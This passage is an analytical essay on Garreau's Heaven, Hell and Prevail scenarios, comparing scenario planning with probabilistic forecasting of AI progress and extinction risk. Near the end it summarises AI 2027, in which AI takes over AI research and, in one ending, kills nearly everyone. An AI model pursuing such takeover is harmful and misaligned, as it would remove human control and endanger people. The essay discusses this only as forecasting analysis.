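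Nick Bostrom had already complained in his 2005 review for Scientific American that he could not tell whether Garreau meant all the scenarios as separate possibilities. Besides Heaven, Hell and Prevail, the book has a Curve Scenario and a Singularity Scenario, but these two are better understood as causes. The Curve might lead to a Singularity, which might be heavenly or hellish. Bostrom was not a disinterested reader, since he had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and Garreau had interviewed him for the book, but he was right on this point.

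He also found two different fears in the Hell chapter. Joy feared direct threats to human survival, such as bioterrorism. Leon Kass, who chaired President Bush's Council on Bioethics, feared that the pursuit of technological mastery would undermine human dignity. A society could lose its dignity in Kass's sense while its members lived longer than ever. Kurzweil's Heaven of enhanced and perhaps immortal people is close to what Kass dreaded, so the same events could count as Heaven or Hell depending on who judges them.

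Prevail has a similar flaw. In theory, people steer technology in this scenario, but Garreau's warning signs for it also include Moore's Law running into physical limits, which would require no wisdom or courage from anyone. A future where people steer technology calls for different preparations than one where technology stalls by itself.

This makes Prevail very hard to refute. Garreau says it has unlimited versions and no particular path. It is consistent with technology slowing down, and also with technology racing ahead while society changes in fits and starts. He calls the scenario a "faith in human cussedness" and admits that unkind readers may say it "expects a very large miracle". Wack had shown Shell's managers a "three-miracles" scenario so they would see how much it required them to believe. Garreau also spells out the miracle in his scenario, but he then asks readers to count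 on it, or on many millions of small ones.

Parts of the Prevail scenario can still be tested. If governments repeatedly tried to restrain a dangerous technology and it spread anyway, that would count against Garreau's claim that people pick their futures effectively. If people became lonelier or understood each other less, that would count against Lanier's version. Lanier came close to conceding this in 2011. *The Lanier Effect*, a blog post about an interview he gave to Edge, quotes him as saying that the hopes people had for the internet "haven't delivered in actuality" and that more of the evidence supported a darker interpretation. He also said that internet users had become the product.

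Prevail is therefore partly a claim about the future and partly an attitude. The claim, which could turn out to be false, is that society will not follow technology's curve. The belief that ordinary people will rise to the occasion is closer to a resolution.

### Does Garreau take sides?

Garreau says of his scenarios, "I try not to advocate any of them", but on the same page of the prologue he seems to favor Prevail. He accepts that his interest in it may mark him as an optimist. He thinks it makes a better story, because the people in it struggle and make choices, and he thinks it is more faithful to history.

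Garreau does give Lanier's critics their say. He includes Kurzweil's charge of "engineer's pessimism" and reports that many of Lanier's peers consider him a heretic. But the design of his set of scenarios favors Prevail. He tests Heaven and Hell as predictions, while he counts Prevail's vagueness as one of its more plausible features. He then adds a chapter called "Transcend", about people who want to enhance human beings, which he connects to Prevail's goal of controlling our own evolution. Thompson is surely right to take the extra chapter as a sign of where Garreau stands.

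A set of scenarios meant to show what might happen shouldn't favour one, but favouring one may be reasonable if the aim is to influence the future. Long before Garreau, planners called scenarios of this second kind normative. Julien, Lamonde and Latouche (1975), in *La méthode des scénarios en prospective*, distinguished normative scenarios, which start from a desirable future, from exploratory ones, which start from the present and work forward. Jay Ogilvy, the philosopher among GBN's founders, became the main advocate of normative scenarios at GBN.

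In *Futures studies and the human sciences*, an essay that first appeared in 1992, Ogilvy (2004) discusses one possible defence of them, in which futurists might show that their field is a science and then, being good and caring people, use it to make the world better. This would not help Garreau much, because his hopes are part of the story itself and not a use he makes of it afterwards. Ogilvy (2011), in *Facing the fold*, is more helpful. He regrets that utopian thinking has disappeared and recommends a "scenaric stance", which means keeping hopeful and disastrous futures in mind at once.

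For Ogilvy, the attitude belongs to the person considering all the scenarios, but Garreau made it the content of one of them, Prevail. This explains why Prevail seems so much less definite than the other two. The drawback is that a reader who simply believes in Prevail may stop worrying about Hell, which a reader who takes Ogilvy's stance would keep doing. A normative scenario can also be much more specific than Garreau's. *Flight of the Flamingos*, the hopeful story from Mont Fleur, included a political settlement and slow economic growth.

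Another question is whose desirable future it is. The futurist Richard Slaughter considered Ogilvy's 1992 essay one of the best ever written on the foundations of the field. But in his Foresight International review of Ogilvy's 2002 book, *Creating Better Futures*, he criticized Ogilvy for writing only about the United States and for leaving out people's interest in freeing themselves from oppression. Garreau is open to the same criticism when he writes that "our values can and do shape our future", because his law-school story includes a class of people, the Rest, who have no say in that future.

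### The Prevail Project

Garreau joined Arizona State University in 2010 and founded the Prevail Project there, subtitled "Wise Governance for Challenging Futures". Its most visible product was a website. According to ASU News' *Prevail Project launches global gathering place*, the site opened with essays on what prevailing meant to Ogilvy, the novelist Bruce Sterling, the futurist Jamais Cascio, the architecture critic Witold Rybczynski and the environmentalist Bill McKibben. Readers could join discussion groups on subjects such as human enhancement and learning, and could become authors.

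McKibben had appeared in the Hell chapter of *Radical Evolution*. For the website, he wrote about non-violent resistance to a tar-sands oil pipeline and warned that the odds were still against the protesters. Like Joy, he believed that things were going badly but that people could act.

Garreau told ASU News that the project would try to speed up society's response until it matched or exceeded the pace of technological change. If technology is improving exponentially, that response would have to become exponential too, whereas Lanier was content for his ramp to stay gradual. Ogilvy's essay for the launch quoted Lanier's phrase about a "gradual ramp", so the site began with both versions of Prevail and no apparent attempt to reconcile them.

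The novelist David Brin recommended the site in *Taking on Ambitious Projects* (2011), but called the project "still kind of amorphous". The launch plans fit that description. They offered people places to talk, but did not commit the project to slowing or speeding up any particular technology, which was Garreau's own test of whether people were prevailing. But the project lasted some years, and in March 2017 Garreau's biography as an Arizona State University professor still listed it among his current passions.

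### A similar position in 2026

In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), the AI researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a more concrete position, between people who expect superintelligence to remake society and people who defend the status quo. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. Nobody seems to have compared this position with Prevail, but it is very close to Lanier's claim that technology can follow a curve while its social effects do not.

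Kapoor and his co-authors also describe a "growing chasm" between how well AI performs on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Lanier similarly distinguished closed systems, which people can measure, from the rest of life. He thought human nature would always be beyond measurement, but the chasm is in the performance of present AI systems, and later ones could narrow it.

The two positions differ on what happens next. Slow institutions may delay the effects of AI, but delay doesn't make the effects good, and institutions can be slow to protect people as well as to adopt a product. Kapoor and his co-authors call for institutional reform, and consider the resilience of society the most neglected defence against AI risks. Garreau trusted ordinary people to rise to the occasion, as the British did against the Third Reich, although Britain in 1940 also had radar, a navy and a working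 government.

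## How does the method compare with putting probabilities on AI risk?

In the months before September 2015, Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and many AI researchers warned that machines more intelligent than people could destroy humanity. Garreau was astonished at how quickly the mood in Silicon Valley had swung from Heaven to Hell. In *Stratfor on How Machines Could Affect Human Life*, written for the geopolitical analysis company Stratfor, Garreau (2015) accepted both stories as "perfectly credible and legitimate possible futures" but objected that many of their advocates presented them as "stone-cold predictions".

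The complaint fits Ray Kurzweil, who had predicted human-level machine intelligence in 2029 and the Singularity in 2045. It doesn't fit Hawking well, because he told the BBC in December 2014 that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", and a statement with "could" is closer to a scenario than to a prediction. Garreau also uses "could" when he summarizes the warnings, and he says the people giving them are "not wrong". Hawking didn't say how likely he thought this outcome was, and Garreau didn't raise the question.

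Garreau's evidence that people can avoid such a fate is that nobody had used a nuclear weapon in war for seventy years. Bill Joy and others put this down to luck. Garreau answers that when a species makes its own luck for millennia, you have to start wondering how. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent every year, the chance of seventy years without one would still have been about even (0.99⁷⁰ ≈ 0.49). At 3 per cent a year, it would have been about 12 per cent. Seventy years without nuclear war are therefore decent evidence against a very high risk, but nobody can tell from them whether people were skilful or the risk was small and the war happened not to occur.

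Garreau hopes for a "second curve", the acceleration of society's response that he had wanted from the Prevail Project. He thinks "we have a shot" if ordinary people provide it from the bottom up. His modern example is United Flight 93, whose passengers fought the hijackers on 11 September 2001 after learning by phone what was happening. They understood the danger because other hijacked planes had already hit their targets. Nobody could learn about a catastrophe that ends humanity from an earlier one. Garreau also cites eBay again, but its number of users doesn't measure how fast people respond to danger. Without such a measure, nobody can tell whether the second curve is catching up with the first.

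### Unlikely is not the same as unimportant

In *Radical Evolution*, Garreau objected to probabilities as well as predictions. He wrote that it is "dangerously wrong to assign probabilities to scenarios" and ignore the ones that seem unlikely, since history's real shocks come from events of low probability and high impact. He is right that planners should not ignore unlikely scenarios, but that is no reason to avoid assigning probabilities to them.

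Suppose a town faces a 2 per cent chance of a flood that would destroy 1,000 houses and a 50 per cent chance of a storm that would destroy 10. The expected loss, which is the probability multiplied by the size of the loss, is 20 houses for the flood and 5 for the storm. A council that looked only at likelihood would prepare for the storm, even though the expected loss from the flood is four times as large.

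Nobody knows that the chance of a flood is exactly 2 per cent, but the council only needs a rough estimate. The flood has the larger expected loss as long as its probability is above half a per cent, so precision matters only if the estimate is close to that figure. Comparing expected losses is harder to trust for human extinction. The loss would be so large that almost any probability above zero makes the expected loss enormous, and the answer then depends on a small probability that nobody can check.

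The American military had a good scenario for the attack on Pearl Harbor, Garreau's example of a neglected shock, but was surprised anyway. In March 1941, two American commanders in Hawaii, Frederick Martin and Patrick Bellinger, had written a report that described a surprise dawn attack by aircraft from carriers.

Garreau's position was normal among scenario planners. Millett (2014), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, recalls that the first generation of planners at Shell, GBN and the research institute SRI International was "adamant" that probabilities should not be used with scenarios. He also wonders whom they were arguing with, because very few analysts had used probabilities to generate scenarios.

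The planners have a better argument than Garreau's. A scenario is a long series of events, and each one makes the whole less likely. If a scenario has ten events, each with an 80 per cent chance of following from the last, the whole scenario has about an 11 per cent chance. A very detailed scenario has almost no chance of happening, so a board learns very little from ranking several of them by probability.

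Derbyshire, in *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, proposes replacing probabilities with the economist G. L. S. Shackle's ratings of how much each outcome would surprise someone. Several rival outcomes can all be entirely unsurprising, so the ratings don't have to add up to 100 per cent as probabilities do. This is a sensible way to decide which futures deserve a workshop, but it is much less help to someone who has to divide a fixed budget between two plausible dangers.

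### What vivid stories do to judgement

People find chains of events too convincing. In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely the Soviet Union was to invade Poland and then break off relations with the United States. The second group gave a probability about three times as high, even though a break that follows an invasion cannot be more likely than a break for any reason.

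The psychologist Philip Tetlock found something similar with scenario exercises. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected forecasts from political experts over nearly twenty years. Experts who combined many smaller ideas and changed their minds more readily, whom he called foxes, forecast better than those who explained the world with one big idea, whom he called hedgehogs. Imagining more futures ought therefore to help hedgehogs by making them think more like foxes.

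Around the time of Quebec's independence referendum, Tetlock asked experts how likely Canada was to break up. Their initial probabilities for the basic outcomes added up to about 100 per cent. They then considered more specific paths, with different combinations of separatist election victories, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of acrimony, and gave each a probability. According to Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, the total rose to 158 per cent on average and 209 per cent among foxes. When the experts had to bring the total back to 100, the foxes did not return to their original estimates, and their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level.

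Econlib (2006) reports that Tetlock ran a similar exercise on the Japanese economy, and that such exercises led people to assign higher probabilities to events that didn't happen. LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of *Expert Political Judgment* notes that the effect was larger for experts than for dilettantes, and for scenarios of change than for the status quo, and that more detail strengthened the effect. This counts against a book like *Radical Evolution*, which is all about change and full of detail.

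The evidence on accuracy is weaker than the evidence on inflated totals because it comes from only a few questions. One of them could easily have gone the other way, since Quebec voted to stay in Canada in October 1995 by little more than one percentage point. An expert who had raised the probability of a break-up lost points for it, but hadn't necessarily judged badly.

Planners could also answer that Tetlock's exercise was different from theirs. He asked people to put a probability on every branch, which the GBN generation refused to do, so planners might take his result as support for their ban on probabilities. I don't think the ban would solve the problem, though.

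 People can come to believe a vivid story without ever writing a number beside it.

Later work is more favourable to scenarios. *Using scenarios to forecast outcomes of a refugee crisis* (Wicke, 2019) cites research in which training in scenario generation brought some benefit. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that less than an hour of training against common biases improved accuracy by 6 to 11 per cent in a four-year series of tournaments. An early version of the scenario training encouraged people to imagine more futures but also warned them against probabilities that add up to more than 100 per cent, which may be why it did not repeat the Canadian result.

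### What planners can show for their work

Scenario planners mostly don't claim to improve forecasts. In *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, Ramirez, Lang and colleagues describe how Fazer, a Finnish food company, used scenarios to question its official future. Planners listed 15 assumptions behind the current strategy and built scenarios that challenged the most important ones. Managers had thought of climate change mainly as a matter of cutting emissions, but one scenario led them to consider what would happen to their crops if the world's countermeasures failed.

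That is a real change in what a company thinks about, but the article's co-authors include managers from Fazer and the other firm it describes. The article reports how much time the firms saved by using AI to write the scenarios, about 50 per cent at Fazer, but gives no figures for better decisions.

*Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study of a longer test at NASA's Johnson Space Center. In 2005 the centre's new director asked for a twenty-year strategy. A team from outside the leadership wrote three scenarios, including one in which the centre linked NASA with commercial and international partners. Many leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic, and at a retreat in 2006 they rejected the scenarios and wrote their own, based on the old assumptions. The idea of linking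 partners survived, and the centre later formed alliances with industry and created the post of chief technologist.

The rejected scenario was a good one, since SpaceX has carried NASA's astronauts to the space station since 2020. It is harder to tell whether the scenario changed the centre, because the study was co-written by someone who had worked inside NASA for more than three decades, and there was no similar space centre that hadn't used scenarios to compare it with. NASA had also begun paying companies to develop cargo spacecraft in 2006, which would have pushed the centre towards industry anyway.

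Chermack and his co-authors, who are prominent in the field, also include a less favorable study. It examined public climate reports from 24 large Australian companies and found that many treated scenario planning as "box-ticking". Most gave little detail about their assumptions, and only some cited concrete changes in investment or business models. The best recent evidence suggests that scenarios can change what managers discuss, and sometimes what they do, if somebody with authority wants to use them.

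### How to score a forecast

Forecasters have an easier time showing whether they are any good. The usual measure is the Brier score,

*B* = (*f* − *o*)²,

where *f* is the probability given to an event, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible score. Someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25 every time. Honesty pays on average: a forecaster who believes that rain has a 70 per cent chance can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, and 0.30 by claiming to be certain.

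*Forecasting tournaments* (2014) describes how five research programmes competed on this measure over more than 200 questions from the American intelligence community, on subjects from oil prices to clashes in the East China Sea. Some philosophers and economists doubt that a unique event can have a probability at all. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) note the reply that every event is unique in some way, and that its probability depends on which class of similar events one compares it with. That class is obvious for oil prices but not for the arrival of machines more intelligent than people.

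In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters (people with outstanding records on earlier questions) and 80 experts estimated the risk of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38 per cent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3 per cent. After months of debate, the two groups' estimates were little closer.

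Nobody can pay a forecaster for correctly predicting human extinction, so the organisers rewarded participants on such questions for predicting what other skilled forecasters would say. This encourages careful thought but cannot reveal an error that everyone shares.

In "Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament" (2025), the institute checked the forecasts on questions that had come due. One question was whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3 per cent and the experts 8.6 per cent. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached that standard in July 2025. The superforecasters' Brier score on that question is 0.95 and the experts' is 0.84, both worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50 per cent would have received. Across four questions on AI progress,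 the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and the experts 24.6 per cent.

GBN's founders had warned about this kind of failure at turning points. But the forecasters, unlike Garreau, wrote down numbers, so readers can see the size and direction of their error.

The superforecasters' short-term errors don't establish that they were also wrong about extinction. That risk depends on how advanced machines behave and how people respond, as well as on the pace of progress. The institute also found no clear relation between accuracy on the short-term questions and views about long-term risk.

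Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence about longer horizons in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*. They scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked as far as 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not which borders would change. The researchers deliberately chose things that change slowly and rarely to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of success, an advantage that people forecasting AI don't have.

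### How far apart forecasters are now

In "Q3.5 Timelines Update" (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its estimates of how long advanced AI will take to arrive. Its forecasters all think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

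The researcher Ege Erdil gave later dates in "AI researchers debate what we should do next", which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published the same month. Erdil saw about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

These forecasts are for different events, so the exact difference between them means little, but they are far apart for people looking at the same technology. The disagreement matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to spend the money this year or over the next fourteen. It matters less to someone deciding whether to prepare at all, because even 20 per cent is ten times the chance of the flood in the earlier example and far too high to ignore.

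Neither forecast gives the probability of disaster, because very capable AI could lead to Heaven, Hell or Prevail, and knowing when it will arrive doesn't tell us which.

### Stories with questions attached

The two methods answer different questions, so several people have tried to combine them. *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2021), first published in Foreign Affairs in 2020, proposes starting with scenarios and then writing clusters of questions that forecasters can answer in the near term. The answers give early evidence of which scenario is coming. Their follow-up, *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?* (Tetlock and Scoblic, 2021), describes the disagreement they hope to bridge. Planners think there are too many possible futures to judge anything but plausibility, while forecasters think they can estimate the odds.

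Forecasters could put probabilities on Garreau's early warning signs if the signs were worded more precisely. His sign that researchers voluntarily stop dangerous work, for example, could become the question of whether a leading AI company will halt a named line of research for at least six months before the end of 2028. Suppose forecasters think a halt has a 60 per cent chance if Prevail is under way and a 20 per cent chance if Hell is. Someone who considered the two scenarios equally likely before seeing a halt should afterwards put Prevail at 75 per cent, which is 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2). If a halt were equally likely in both scenarios, seeing one would not change the estimate.

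This calculation treats Prevail and Hell as the only possibilities, but a halt might be just as likely in the future that Garreau left out, where people choose badly. A method that combines scenarios with probabilities therefore needs a category for futures that no scenario describes.

"AI 2027", which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, combines the methods differently. It tells a single story, almost month by month, in which AI takes over AI research and soon surpasses people at everything. Near the end, the story splits into two endings. In one, the companies keep racing and AI kills nearly everyone, and in the other, they slow down, keep control and prosper. A small committee's vote decides between them, so the story has a Hell, something like a Heaven, and a human choice, though ordinary people have little part in that choice.

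Alongside its story, AI 2027 included probability estimates of when AI would reach milestones such as outperforming the best human programmers. The forecasters considered 2027 the single most likely year, but thought the main milestones were more likely than not to come later, so the title did not give their median forecast. A reader who remembered the story without checking the estimates would have come away with an earlier date than the forecasters believed, and with far too much confidence in a plot that depends on a long chain of events.

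The group has also changed its estimates without changing the story. Its November 2026 update again gives 2027 as the likely year for AI that can replace the best AI researchers, which is the year such AI arrives in the story.
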